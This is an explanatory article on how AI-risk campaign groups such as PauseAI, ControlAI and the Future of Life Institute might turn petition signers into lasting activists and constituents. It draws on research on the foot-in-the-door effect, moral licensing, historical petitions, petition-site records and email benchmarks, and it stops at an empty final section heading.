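# Turning AI risk petition signers into lasting activists and constituents

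## What follow-up after a petition is, and which AI groups do it

Petition follow-up is a campaign's contact with people after they sign, including emails, phone calls, further requests and invitations to meetings. Unions, charities, environmental groups and political parties all do it. Campaigns about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) started later because they are newer. Most of them concern superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform every human at practically every mental task. Campaigners fear that such a system could escape control and cause human extinction, and they want governments to forbid or delay its development. They collect voters' names because governments answer to voters.

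The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) is a good example of what people sign. In one sentence, it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The institute is a non-profit that also published a well-known open letter in March 2023 asking for a pause in AI training. Its site showed 71,390 signatures on the statement on 26 July 2026, but PauseAI's newsletter post *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* had put the total at 100,000 the month after the launch. The institute's page doesn't explain the lower figure, so it's safest to cite the site's number with its date.

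### From a signature to a leadership role

People who sign a petition give the campaign their name and usually an email address. Some forms also ask for a postcode, which is valuable because it links the signer to a particular legislator, though sometimes it isn't exact enough. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, requires a ZIP code on its *Reach Your Officials About AI* contact form, and also a home address from anyone who wants to write to a state representative.

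A group also needs permission to write to signers again, which they don't automatically give by signing. Someone who wants superintelligence banned may not want a newsletter. The institute's 71,390 signatures include 5,000 from a parallel petition by Ekō, another campaigning organisation. Whether the institute may email those people depends on what they agreed to when they signed Ekō's petition.

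A campaign can also use the number of signatures right away, without asking signers to do anything more. In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety announced that it would give legislators the signatures from Team Human, a drive in which online video creators asked their followers to endorse a global slowdown of AI development. Follow-up is for campaigns that want signers to do more than sign.

Suppose Ruth, who lives in Leeds, watches a video and then signs a group's petition against superintelligence. The group thanks her on the confirmation page and suggests that she share the petition. The same day, it sends a welcome email explaining who it is. A week later it emails again, urging her to write to her MP and linking to an action tool, a web page that finds a person's representatives and helps send them a message. The Center for AI Safety's tool, for example, drafts a message around topics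 the visitor picks, which the visitor can edit before sending. The group then invites Ruth to a talk in Leeds. She goes, and somebody takes her phone number.

Software has handled nearly every step so far, so another thousand signers like Ruth would cost the group almost nothing. The next step, the volunteer call, is her onboarding and takes a person's time. Someone has to ring Ruth, ask what she's good at and how much time she has, and find her a first job. After the call she joins a local group, and a year later she is running it. *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders*, an advertisement from the American campaign group, describes such a role as a part-time volunteer post of five to ten hours a week.

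Ruth's path is a composite, and most signers would leave it early. To campaigners, an ask is a specific request for action, such as "write to your MP about this bill". An email that only tells Ruth the news contains no ask. An engagement ladder is a planned series of asks that rise in effort and responsibility, from signing to leading others. Beautiful Trouble's *Ladder of engagement*, part of an online toolkit for activists, traces the idea to Sherry Arnstein's 1969 article "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" and credits Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign with making it popular. Planners who follow the toolkit start with the top rung, which is what they most want people to do, such as founding a local chapter. They then work out the easier asks that could lead there. The group is also meant to listen more to people higher up the ladder, replacing mass emails with conversations.

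The ladder is the group's plan, but people can take the steps in any order. Ruth might go to a meeting because a friend is going, before she has written to her MP.

The conversion rate is the share of people at one step who take the next. Beautiful Trouble gives a small example from Uganda, where the Integrity Campaign wanted the government to release relief money it had promised to young people during the COVID-19 pandemic. The campaign first held an online training in nonviolent campaigning, which 70 people attended. It then invited them to a conference, and 45 came, a conversion rate of 64%. The campaign added those 45 to a closed WhatsApp group and gave them small tasks, which grew into posting together on Twitter every Friday. Some of them later appeared in photos and videos supporting the cause, and the government eventually released the money. Beautiful Trouble believes that asking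 people to do gradually more turned loosely interested people into committed ones. That's hard to know from one campaign, since the people who came to the second event were presumably keener to begin with.

A conversion rate means little without its denominator and time period. Suppose a group has 10,000 signers and working email addresses for 9,000 of them. It emails them an appeal, 2,700 people open it, and 270 write to their MP within a week. The group can truthfully report a rate of 10% (of those who opened the email), 3% (of those who received it) or 2.7% (of everyone who signed). If the appeal ran for a year, all three rates would probably be higher.

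Rates also multiply down the ladder. Suppose, using a made-up rate, that one in five people at each step of Ruth's sequence went on to the next. Then 10,000 signers would become 2,000 readers of the welcome email, 400 people who write to an MP, 80 at an event, 16 on a volunteer call, about three in a local group and an expected number of leaders below one. Real people skip steps, but a group that wants ten local leaders would benefit from doing this calculation with its own numbers before designing a seven-step ladder.

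Attrition is the loss of supporters over time, when they unsubscribe, ignore messages or leave a group. It differs from a failure to convert. The 25 Ugandan trainees who missed the conference may have kept supporting the campaign, and Ruth can turn down three events and still write to her MP every spring. Attrition is easy to overlook because people who ignore every email stay on the list until someone removes them. A mailing list can therefore grow every month while fewer people read what the group sends.

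### Mobilizing and organizing

Hahrie Han, an American political scientist, divides the sequence differently in her 2014 book *How Organizations Develop Activists*. She defines mobilizing, as quoted in the Commons Library's review of the book, as "strategies intended to activate people already motivated for action". Mobilizers take people as they are and generally aim for quantity, such as more signatures or more emails to an MP. Organizing means "cultivating people's motivation, skills, and capacities for further activism and leadership". Organizers hope to change people so that they can do more the following year. Han calls mobilizing transactional and organizing transformational.

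ControlAI, a campaign group that wants superintelligence prohibited, has a *Write to your representative* page that is almost purely mobilizing. Visitors copy a prewritten email, fill in the official's title and name, and send it. They need no new skills and meet nobody. PauseCon, a training event for volunteers that PauseAI first held in June 2025, is an example of organizing. Its success depends on what the volunteers can do afterwards, which attendance doesn't measure.

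Both email and meetings can be used for mobilizing or organizing. A local chapter that only hands its members leaflets to distribute is still mobilizing. A letter-writing workshop is mobilizing if it only produces emails, but it's also organizing if the people who come get to know each other and learn to write a good letter unaided. PauseAI US was holding these workshops regularly in 2024 on Discord, an online chat service, according to *AMA: PauseAI US needs money*, and used some of them to get people to email and call the California legislature during hearings on the AI bill SB 1047. A group can do both mobilizing and organizing, and Han found that the local groups with the most engaged members did.

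### Activists and constituents

Good follow-up can turn petition signers into activists, constituents, or some of each. Activists work for a group repeatedly. They turn up, take on jobs, and perhaps run things. Every voter is technically a constituent, but here the term means a voter who contacts their legislator, because an MP can't take account of a worry that nobody has mentioned to her.

A person can be an activist or a constituent without being both. A retired man who writes to his MP about AI twice a year but never answers an invitation is only a constituent. A foreign student who designs a group's leaflets every week is an activist, but she isn't a constituent because she can't vote where she lives. Ruth may well be both by the time she runs the Leeds group, though plenty of busy organisers probably haven't written to their own MP in months.

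*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (2026), by Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes of PauseAI, argues that a campaign needs constituents as well as experts to brief politicians. They imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk, more or less believes it, and does nothing, because acting would use up political capital and her voters write to her about other subjects. They also report that Saskia Bricmont, a real member of that parliament, agreed with PauseAI's position at its Brussels conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support. This is PauseAI's own account, in a post that also appeals for funding, and one politician's remark can't show that letters would have moved her. The example does at least illustrate something a list of signatures doesn't do, which is show a politician that her own voters keep raising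 AI risk.

If all 71,390 of the Future of Life Institute's signatures came from Britain, they would average about 110 for each of the 650 seats in the House of Commons. The true number must be far smaller, since people in any country could sign. An MP can't tell from the total on the website how many of her own constituents signed, and she may never hear from any of them unless somebody asks them to write to her.

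A group can count its activists from attendance lists and completed tasks, but constituents are harder to count. An action tool can record that a message was sent, but only the legislator's office knows whether anyone read it. If a signer writes from her own email account, the group has no record of it and its database lists her as a one-time signer, meaning someone who signed and took no further recorded action. Some one-time signers may therefore be doing what the campaign hoped for, but the group can't tell how many from its mailing list alone.

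### ControlAI, PauseAI Global and PauseAI US

ControlAI is a non-profit set up in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI start-up Conjecture. Its staff brief lawmakers, but unlike the PauseAI groups, it doesn't organise demonstrations, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (2025). ControlAI sends its supporters a newsletter with requests to act, gives them a tool for writing to their representatives, and invites them to join local Citizens Chapters.

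PauseAI Global, often just called PauseAI, began in 2023 under the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma. It has been a Dutch foundation since February 2024, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*. It wants to pause development of the most advanced general-purpose AI and eventually secure that pause through a binding international treaty. Volunteers do much of its work through national groups, which usually look after local ones.

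PauseAI US is a separate non-profit corporation, registered in California in January 2024. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that Holly Elmore is its founder and executive director, and its Idealist directory entry, *PauseAI US*, lists petitioning and grassroots lobbying among its activities. PauseAI Global has since withdrawn its endorsement of the American group's current leadership. Readers were discussing that announcement by early September 2026 under the title *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. An older PauseAI page still names PauseAI US as a national organisation in the network, so totals that PauseAI published before the break may include American volunteers.

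## Theories of why a signer might do more

Suppose Ruth, the Leeds signer, writes to her MP a week after signing. The petition may have prompted her, or she might have written anyway. There are four main accounts of how a signature relates to later effort. On the consistency account, signing changes how people see themselves, so they agree more readily to a larger request. On the satisfaction account, signing satisfies people's sense of duty, so they do less afterwards. On the identification account, organisers mainly learn from a petition whom to approach. On the development account, people become willing to do more after they sign because of the relationships, skills and responsibilities they gain in the group.

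Different theories can be true of different people on the same mailing list. They matter in practice because they lead to different recommendations for the second ask, which is a group's first request after the signature.

### Consistency

Salespeople and fundraisers have long made a small request before a larger one, a technique psychologists call the foot in the door. Freedman and Fraser's *Compliance without Pressure* (1966) found that people who had agreed to a small request were more likely to agree to a larger one, even when a different person made the second request.

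The usual explanation is self-perception theory, which holds that people work out what they are like partly by looking at what they have done. A person who has signed a petition about AI concludes that she cares about AI, and writing to her MP then seems in character. This should only happen if the first act took enough effort to be evidence of what she cares about, and if the second is on the same subject. Signing an online petition probably takes too little effort. In Lee and Hsieh's petition experiment (*Does Slacktivism Hurt Activism?*, 2013), participants rated the difficulty of signing at an average of 1.35 on a scale from one to five.

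*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) combined 217 results from experiments on how one good deed affects the next choice. In foot-in-the-door experiments that asked for help, such as volunteering or giving blood, the first request raised later helping by 0.44 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Across the other experiments that measured a later good deed, the average effect was about zero. The results didn't fit self-perception theory very well, because once the researchers allowed for overlaps between types of study, it made no clear difference whether the first act was real or imagined, or whether both acts concerned the same subject.

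The consistency account has some support, because the foot-in-the-door studies are the closest match to a petition followed by a harder request. Those studies were small, though, averaging about 96 people each. A group that accepts this account would make the second request soon, keep it on the same subject, make it somewhat harder than signing, and remind people that they signed. For example, it could write, "You signed our petition last week. Will you tell your MP why?"

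### Satisfaction

Critics of online activism call it slacktivism, and worry that an easy click leaves people less willing to help further. Jung, Dai and Albarracin (2023) discuss two reasons why signers might not do more. One is moral licensing, in which a past good deed makes people feel freer to skip the next one. The other is weak accountability, since someone who signs on a website and knows nobody in the campaign won't disappoint anyone by stopping there. Licensing would make a signer less likely to write to their MP than if they had never seen the petition, whereas weak accountability only means that signing gives them no extra reason to write.

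The evidence for moral licensing has weakened. Two earlier reviews put the average effect at about 0.3 standard deviations. Kuper and Bott (2019) reanalysed the data in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results, and got 0.18 with one method and roughly zero with another. Ferguson and colleagues found a reliable licensing effect only where the later behaviour was a bad act, such as cheating. Ignoring an email about AI policy is hardly a bad act of that kind, so their findings suggest that licensing poses little risk to a campaign.

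A less reassuring meta-analysis, *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025), combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correcting for publication bias, it estimated a licensing effect of 0.51 standard deviations when others were watching and almost exactly zero when nobody was. If that's right, people do less after a good deed because they have already looked good to somebody, and signing privately does little to discourage further action.

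Experiments on token support, meaning small displays of backing for a cause that take little effort or money, also disagree. Lee and Hsieh invited some American online workers to sign a petition matching their own view on gun control. Of those who signed, 63% later offered money to a related charity, against 47% of people who had received no invitation. Signers also said they were more willing to write to the government, but not to attend a protest. *Signing online petitions dampens donations* (Nanyang Technological University, Singapore, 2024) reports that students who signed a petition were half as likely to donate to their chosen cause as those who didn't. According to Ferguson and colleagues' summary, Kristofferson and colleagues (2014) found licensing when people made both the token gesture and the later choice in public, and consistency when they made the gesture privately.

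Like many campaigns, Ruth's group used its confirmation page to suggest that she share the petition. If the satisfaction account is right, this is a poor second request, because it gives her public credit before anyone has asked her for anything harder. The NTU researchers suggest asking people to share what they did only after they have donated. An AI group could likewise ask signers to write to their MPs before asking them to share. It would probably collect fewer signatures, because some people who would have shared the petition would close the page before being asked.

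### Identification

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, notes in *Recruitment by Petition* (2016) that rulers have often ignored petitions and that organisers have often known they would. He argues that many organisers petitioned anyway to recruit supporters, so the readers who mattered most were the people canvassers asked to sign.

His main case is the American campaign against slavery. In 1836 the House of Representatives adopted the gag rule, under which it set antislavery petitions aside. Campaigners had sent 159 petitions to the two Congresses of 1833 to 1837, and they sent over 5,000 to the next one. Nearly half of all the antislavery petitions went to congressmen from other districts, which would do little to pressure the signers' own representatives. Many went to John Quincy Adams, a former president, who organisers knew would try to read them out in the chamber.

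Campaigners also kept their own records of who had signed. In 1839 William Duvall of Cayuga County, New York, sent Congress a petition whose signatures were all in the same handwriting, apparently his, with a note explaining that he had the original. Defenders of slavery called such petitions frauds, but the local antislavery society could use the original as a list of supporters. Canvassers knew more than was on the list, because they had met the signers and could find them again.

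Carpenter calls agreement with a petition a "noisy but useful indicator" of whether someone will put in further effort. His data on 937 counties fit that description. Counties with more signers per head in 1837–39 gave more votes in 1844 to the Liberty Party, the first antislavery party. A statistical model using those petitions and data on each county's population and economy accounted for 33% of the variation in the vote. The same model accounted for 24% when it used petitions from 1843–45, around the time of the election.

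In a much older case, 133 citizens of Nîmes, in southern France, signed a Protestant list of grievances in March 1561 and attended the town meeting that received it. Another 188 men signed soon afterwards. Men of higher status tended to sign earlier, which may have reassured those who signed later. Signers were also more likely to appear later among the members and leaders of the town's Protestant community.

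Carpenter is cautious about causation because organisers didn't choose places at random, and the petitions may only have been the first to reveal feelings that people already had. That would be a serious problem for the consistency account but hardly one for the identification account, in which the purpose of a petition is to detect existing feelings.

Both campaigns used mild wording to attract people who were unsure. More than three quarters of the early antislavery petitions asked for abolition in the District of Columbia, although the main antislavery society wanted immediate abolition everywhere. The Nîmes grievances avoided some disputed religious points so that reform-minded Catholics could sign. Mild wording brings in more names but makes each name less informative about the signer's views. Someone who signs the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence statement might want an international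 treaty, or might simply dislike technology companies.

Carpenter expects petitions to be most useful for recruitment on issues that don't divide the main parties, because party membership is then a poor guide to who agrees. AI risk is probably such an issue in most countries. A group that accepts his account would use its second request to find the signers who will do more. It might email every signer within a day or two to ask whether they would take a phone call or come to a meeting, then spend its staff time on those who say yes. It would avoid a slow series of small requests, because the keenest signers could lose interest while they wait.

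### Petitions as structure tests

Jane McAlevey, an American union organiser and writer, used petitions as "structure tests" to measure how strong a union was. Suppose a hospital employs 200 nurses. The organisers have a list of all 200, and nurses who support the union ask each colleague face to face to sign a petition. If 150 sign, the union has 75% of the workforce and can consider riskier action, such as a strike, but if only 60 sign, it isn't ready.

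The ward totals also show organisers where they have work to do. If 18 of the 20 nurses on one ward sign and only 3 of the 20 on another, the second ward needs more attention, and the nurse who carried the petition round it may have less influence there than the organisers thought.

An open web petition can't provide this because nobody knows how many people saw it and decided not to sign. The Future of Life Institute can count its signatures, but it can't say what share of readers signed. The non-signers include opponents, people who meant to come back later, and most of the world's population, who have never heard of the statement. In the hospital, somebody can identify each nurse who hasn't signed and ask her why.

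The web petition also lacks the personal request. A nurse who signs has said yes to a colleague she will see tomorrow, perhaps knowing that her manager may find out. Ruth filled in a form after watching a video. The nurse's signature is better evidence that she will turn up next time, but it's harder to get.

AI groups could still run a rough structure test in a small enough setting. A PauseAI volunteer who works in a university department of 40 people could ask all 40 to sign a letter to the local MP. Asking every colleague would be fairly uncomfortable, which is part of why the result would be meaningful. If 25 agreed, the group would learn more about its local strength than it would from 25 website signatures from unknown places.

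### Development

Many organisers would object that sorting signers by how enthusiastic they are now misses the people who could become enthusiastic. Beautiful Trouble repeats the organisers' maxim that "activities attract, relationships retain". On this account, Ruth may have no motivation to lead a group in Leeds on the day she signs. She acquires it by making friends there, learning to run a meeting, and having people rely on her.

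The antislavery petitions also offer some evidence for this. *When Canvassers Became Activists* (Carpenter and Moore, 2014) examined more than 8,500 of them and found that women who canvassed collected at least 50% more signatures than men who took the same requests to the same places. The paper argues that canvassing gave these women skills and contacts that helped them in later activism. Harvard Gazette's *Foreshadowing feminism* (2014) mentions girls of 11 who helped gather signatures.

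However, the women who gained these skills and contacts were canvassers, and a woman who only signed at her front door had at most a short conversation. For a modern campaign, the study is therefore better evidence for asking signers to collect signatures in person than for collecting more signatures online. It also doesn't settle whether canvassing made women into activists, since those willing to knock on strangers' doors for an unpopular cause in the 1830s may already have been heading for activism. The same doubt applies to research on Freedom Summer, the 1964 voter-registration drive in Mississippi.

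If the development account is right, the second ask should bring the signer into contact with another person rather than give her a harder task to do alone at her computer. A volunteer might ring Ruth, invite her to a meeting and give her a small job to do with someone else, such as preparing questions for a visit to the MP. This approach costs far more per signer than email, and it is slow, so a group should allow months before judging it. It also conflicts with the sorting that the identification account recommends, because a group that rings only those who reply eagerly to its first email will miss any lukewarm signers who could become leaders.

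### Doubts about whether it will help

All four accounts are about willingness, but a willing person may still do nothing if she thinks her effort would be wasted. Lee and Hsieh describe this general difficulty, the collective action problem. Everyone shares in a benefit such as cleaner air, including those who did nothing to bring it about, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. A treaty that prevented dangerous AI would likewise protect Ruth whether or not she wrote a letter, and her one letter is very unlikely to decide whether governments sign.

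A signer may not write to her MP because she doubts her own ability, perhaps because she thinks the MP will ask technical questions that she can't answer. Psychologists call confidence in one's ability to carry out a task self-efficacy. A short guide would help, as would practising with someone who has done it before. Or she may be sure that she can write a good letter but doubt that MPs take any notice. In that case she needs evidence that letters have made a difference rather than a writing guide. Whether people who share a campaign online go on to do more seems to depend partly on whether they believe that taking part makes a difference, and partly on how active they already were.

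Signing may help a little with both. Carpenter suggests that people often gain confidence after signing, because they can see how many others agree. But if a group tells Ruth "Your signature made a huge difference", she may decide that acting is worthwhile, or that she has done enough. It would be safer to tell her what the signatures achieved and what they couldn't. For example, the group might report that the petition won it a meeting with a minister, who said hardly any MPs had raised the subject with her. If that's true, it gives Ruth a reason to believe that a letter would add something.

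### Why a conversion rate can't choose between them

People who take a further step after signing a petition may have been willing to take it whatever the group did. This is called self-selection. Suppose 100 people sign, and 10 of them had already decided to volunteer. The group sends all 100 a series of emails over two months, and only those 10 volunteer. The group can truthfully report that 10% of its signers became volunteers within two months, but the emails achieved nothing, because the same 10 would have volunteered through its website anyway.

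Records of the steps between signing and volunteering can't show whether the ladder works, because determined people do most of what a group asks of them. The 10 volunteers probably opened more emails than the other 90, and perhaps all of them wrote to their MPs first. The group's database would then show that people who write to their MPs go on to volunteer, whether or not writing made them more likely to do so.

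To learn what the emails did, the group needs to know what similar signers would have done without them, which it can find out by splitting its signers at random. Suppose it has 10,000 signers, sends the emails to 5,000 and leaves the others alone for two months. If 650 people volunteer in the half that was sent the emails and 500 in the other, the emails produced about 150 extra volunteers, or 3% of the people who were sent them. The group has to count everyone it assigned to each half, including those who never opened an email, because people who open emails are already keener than the rest. A hundred signers would be too few, because with about five volunteers expected from each half of 50, chance could easily hide a real effect or produce a false one.

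The size of the effect in Lee and Hsieh's experiment depends on who is counted. Their 63% covers only people who chose to sign after receiving an invitation, who may have been readier to donate from the start. The researchers adjusted for age, past giving and attitudes to the issue, which helps but can't account for every difference. Only the invitation was random. Among everyone invited, whether or not they signed, 147 of 266 (55%) offered money to the related charity, against 47% of those who weren't invited. That gap is about half as large as the one for signers, and chance could fairly easily produce it in groups of this size. Across related and unrelated charities combined, the invitation did raise the average donation, from $0.98 to $1.25.

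Comparing emails with silence wouldn't show which account is right, since an email could work by reminding people of their signature or by telling willing people where to go. A group could learn more by splitting its signers three ways, leaving some alone, inviting some to volunteer straight away, and leading the rest to the same invitation through several smaller asks. If the direct invitation did as well as the gradual approach, and both beat silence, the group would have good reason to favour the identification account and drop the intermediate steps. If the gradual approach did better, something about the steps must have helped, and a further test could compare steps taken alone with steps that involve a phone call or a meeting.

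None of this would test the satisfaction account, because everyone in the experiment has already signed. To test it, the group would have to send some of its website visitors straight to the volunteer form, show the others the petition first, and compare the share of all visitors in each set who volunteer.

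## Records of what petition signers do afterwards

Petition websites record the date of every signature, so researchers can follow the same people for years after they first sign. The main studies cover petitions on many subjects, but none is about AI. They still give a campaign some idea of how many signers it will hear from again.

### How many people sign again

*How Activists Are Both Born and Made* (Huang, Suh and colleagues, 2015) studied a 1% sample of people who opened accounts between January 2010 and April 2011 on Change.org, a website where anyone can start a petition. By September 2014, 33.2% of the 21,280 users in the study had signed only one petition, and half had signed no more than three. The 4.6% who had signed more than 100 each accounted for 50.7% of all the signatures.

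The researchers treated signatures less than an hour apart as a single visit. About 44% of users never made a second visit. People who did more on their first visit were more likely to become regulars. Of those who signed at least five petitions on their first visit, 22% went on to make more than 20 visits, compared with 8% of those who signed one. But only 569 people started with five or more signatures, while 16,336 started with one, so roughly 1,300 of the 2,100 people who passed 20 visits had begun with a single signature. A group that phoned only the new signers who signed the most petitions at first would therefore miss most of its future regulars.

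Each time a user's number of visits doubled, the gap between visits shrank by about 8%. The researchers compared users with their own earlier behaviour, so the shorter gaps aren't just the result of less keen users dropping out. This fits the development account, in which taking part makes people more willing to act.

The website may have caused the change, though. The researchers interviewed 14 signers, who rarely visited Change.org unprompted and mostly returned when an email or a Facebook post invited them to sign something. Several thought the site had learned what they cared about, and one said it always sent petitions about animals. Perhaps Change.org got better at choosing what to send users, rather than users becoming more willing to sign. Nobody withheld the emails from a random set of users, so we can't tell from the records how many signatures the emails produced.

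A bigger problem for an AI campaign is that Change.org's records include signatures on any subject. Someone who signs 200 petitions about pets and schools has a habit of signing, but may not be useful to a local group. The records would also count a person who signs one petition on superintelligence and then attends weekly meetings as a one-time signer.

One-time signing was much more common on lapetition.be, a petition site for French speakers. *Power users in online democracy* (Bright, Bermudez et al., 2019) covers almost 850,000 of its users in France between 2006 and 2015. About 78% signed only one petition, and they accounted for almost 40% of the signatures. Part of the difference is probably that everyone in the Change.org study had more than three years to sign again, whereas someone who first used lapetition.be in 2015 had a year at most.

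Bright and colleagues found that people were more likely to become heavy users if they had more free time or if their first experience of the site went well. That suggests a group shouldn't overlook retired people and should tell new signers promptly about any progress. Heavy users also cared about different subjects from everyone else, so a group that plans its campaigns around its most active supporters may misjudge what the other signers want.

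*The Political Click*, by Jungherr and Jürgens, sorted users of the German parliament's petition site by how much they signed and how closely related the subjects were. According to ICTlogy's conference notes, also titled *The political click*, 414,829 people supported just a few petitions, 80,278 supported several unrelated ones, and only 269 signed intensively over a long period. Jungherr and Jürgens concluded that people who signed once or twice had the largest impact. One-time signers provide most of a big petition's signatures, even if the group running it never hears from them again.

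Averages can hide how unevenly people sign. Two papers give different signature totals for the British government's first petition site, which ran from 2006 to 2011. *Rapid rise and decay in petition signing* (2013) gives more than 12 million, and *Investigating Political Participation and Social Information Using Big Data* (2014) gives more than 8 million. Both count over 5 million email addresses, so the average was around two signatures per address. The average on lapetition.be was also about two, but most of its French users signed only once.

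### How many do something harder

Signing a second petition is about as easy as signing the first. Records from the Save Darfur Cause, a Facebook group opposing mass killing in western Sudan, are more useful here because they cover two harder steps, recruiting other members and giving money. Joining the group took a click, much like signing a petition. *The Structure of Online Activism* (Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich, 2014) uses these records for all 1,174,612 people who were members in January 2010, 989 days after the group began.

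The researchers calculated their rates from the 1,085,463 members who had had at least 300 days to act. Of these, 72.19% had recruited nobody and 99.76% had donated nothing. Among those who did donate, 94.72% gave only once, so about 140 people donated a second time.

The most influential 1% of the group's members, together with everyone they had recruited directly or through others, made up 62.84% of the membership. This figure probably overstates how much the group depended on them, since some of their recruits would have joined through another friend.

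Members who found the group on their own had about 3.6 times higher odds of donating than members recruited by a friend, but were only slightly more likely to recruit others. An AI group could record how each signer arrived and check whether those who came on their own do more later. If they do, they might be good people to call first.

Lewis and colleagues' conclusion that Facebook produced an "illusion of activism" seems too strong, because they could see only what members did through the Facebook group. The wider Save Darfur campaign raised more than $1 million by post in its 2008 financial year, while the Facebook group raised $90,776 in its whole recorded history. Some of the postal donors may have been members of the group, but the researchers had no way to match them. A member who marched in Washington or wrote to her senator every month would look inactive in their data. The researchers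 acknowledge that members may have helped in ways they couldn't observe.

### How many respond to an email

AI groups mostly reach their signers by email. The newest large source on typical response rates is the 2026 *Benchmarks* study from M+R, a fundraising and advocacy consultancy for non-profits. It reports figures that 180 organisations, including the Sierra Club, Amnesty International UK and many food banks, supplied about their own programmes. These organisations chose to take part, so they may not be typical, and most of them are unlike a small AI group.

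M+R found that in the median organisation, 2.3% of the people who received an advocacy email in 2025 clicked a link and 1.4% took the requested action. These were easy actions, such as signing a petition or emailing a decision-maker. M+R leaves out phone calls and events because organisations don't track them consistently.

At those rates, a group that emails 10,000 signers can expect about 230 to click and 140 to act. Making the form easier to complete could add at most 90 more people. About 9,770 signers never click, so the group has more to gain from improving the email or asking in another way. Text messages had a higher response rate, 2.6%, but organisations had only 176 mobile subscribers for every 1,000 email subscribers.

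Over the whole year, email produced 0.14 advocacy actions per subscriber. Because one person can take many actions, the share of subscribers who acted could be lower than 14%, and it is well below that if activity is as concentrated as it was on Change.org.

In 2025, the median organisation sent each subscriber 50 emails, of which 31 asked for money and only two asked for political action. Two emails at a 1.4% response rate would produce only about 0.03 actions per subscriber, so much of the 0.14 presumably comes from newsletters and other messages. The figures may not match exactly because M+R calculates each median separately. Still, subscribers who took no political action that year may rarely have been asked to.

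### Four kinds of attrition

Campaigners use "attrition" for at least four things that each call for a different response: unsubscribing, going silent, lapsing between campaigns, and leaving a group.

Unsubscribing is the easiest outcome to count. The median organisation in M+R's study lost 12% of its subscribers this way in 2025, and another 4% because their addresses stopped working. Its list still grew by 5% because new people joined. Unsubscribing doesn't always mean losing interest. Someone might leave a national mailing list because their local group already tells them everything they need to know. The national organisation could offer them one email a month before removing them altogether.

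Some supporters stay subscribed but ignore what they receive. Nonprofit Tech for Good's *email marketing statistics for nonprofits* reports that only 34% of non-profits regularly delete subscribers who don't engage. A group might send these supporters a different kind of request, or ask whether they still want to hear from it.

A lapse between campaigns is a long gap between one action and the next. Suppose Ruth writes to her MP while Parliament is debating an AI bill and writes again two years later, when there is another bill. A database that assumes people are lost after 12 months without action would be wrong about her. Similarly, M+R counts anyone who gave online in 2025 but not in the previous three years as a new donor, even if they gave in 2020. The best response to a lapse may be to wait until there is something worth asking the person to do.

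Someone leaves a group when they stop taking part. If Ruth quits running the Leeds group after a quarrel, the group loses her skills and friendships as well as her time. Her email record may not change, because she still reads the newsletter. The other members will notice first, and one of them should probably ring her.

The open rate, the share of delivered emails that recipients open, is a poor measure of all four, though many groups watch it. Email software usually records an open when the recipient's program downloads a tiny hidden image. Apple Mail can download the image without anyone reading the message, and Visionary Marketing's *email marketing statistics 2026* (2026) claims that most opens recorded from Apple Mail users involve no human. Acoustic (2026), which publishes email marketing benchmarks, says that privacy changes have made the open rate unreliable. Opens can also go uncounted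 when people read email with images switched off.

Even an accurate open rate would be misleading. Suppose a group has 10,000 subscribers and 3,000 of them open its emails, a rate of 30%. If 2,000 people who never open anything unsubscribe, the rate rises to 37.5%, although the number of readers hasn't changed. Opens also don't show whether someone is waiting for the next campaign or has left her local group, since either person might open every email.

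Groups would do better to count unsubscribes directly and record the date of each person's last reply or completed action. MarTech's *3 new email metrics that you need in 2026* (2026) favours replies because they take intent, while people can click by accident. A local group also needs an attendance list and someone to check it for people who have stopped coming.

### From 100,000 signers to 100 activists

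In a hypothetical campaign with invented rates, 5% of the 100,000 signers, or 5,000 people, write to a lawmaker. Of those, 10%, or 500, attend an event. Six months later, 20% of the attendees are still active, leaving 100 activists.

The first rate is optimistic for a single email. At M+R's 1.4%, the campaign would end with 28 activists. It could send several emails, but many of the same people would respond each time, so four emails wouldn't bring in four times as many activists.

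Doubling any one of the three rates gives 200 activists, and so does doubling the list. If 10% write instead of 5%, there are 10,000 letter-writers, 1,000 people at events and 200 activists. If the campaign keeps 40% of the people who attend, it also gets 200, with no extra letters or events. Raising all three rates by about a quarter has the same effect and might be easier than doubling one.

This assumes that the extra people behave like the original ones at every later step, which they may not. If a campaign doubles attendance by offering free pizza, a smaller share of the newcomers than of the original attendees will probably be active six months later.

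The campaign can choose between these improvements by comparing their costs. M+R's organisations paid a median of $2.81 in digital advertising for each new contact. At that price, another 100,000 signers would cost $281,000, or $2,810 for each additional activist. For the same money, the campaign could spend $56 on each of its 5,000 letter-writers, trying to double the number who attend events, or $562 on each of the 500 attendees, trying to double the number who stay active. A phone call costs far less than $56, and $562 would pay for several hours of somebody's time.

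A campaign that buys its signers through advertising should probably try better follow-up before buying more signers, provided the follow-up works. The Save Darfur figures are another reason for caution, since people who joined unprompted donated more often than those recruited by others. If signers from adverts convert at half the usual rate, each additional activist costs $5,620. The answer could be different for a group that gets signers free from a popular video. It might double its list for almost nothing, but it would then need enough volunteers to look after twice as many people at events.

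The list also shrinks while the group decides what to do. M+R's yearly losses of 12% and 4% come to a little over 1.4% a month. If a list of 100,000 loses 1.5% a month and nobody new joins, about 83,400 people remain after a year and 69,600 after two. A campaign that waited two years before asking anyone to write to a lawmaker would get 70 activists instead of 100 at the rates above. Keeping the list at 100,000 would take 1,500 new signers a month, or about $4,200 a month in advertising.

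Real lists probably shrink faster at first. Among people who set up a monthly donation to M+R's organisations, 10% stopped within two months and 29% within a year. Losses then slowed to one or two per cent a month. Donors have a stronger reason to leave than subscribers, because staying costs them money, but new signers may follow a similar pattern. Many signers will also lose interest long before they unsubscribe, and the 1.5% figure excludes them. This gives an AI group another reason to make its first serious request within days of the signature.

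## Experiments on email appeals and escalating requests

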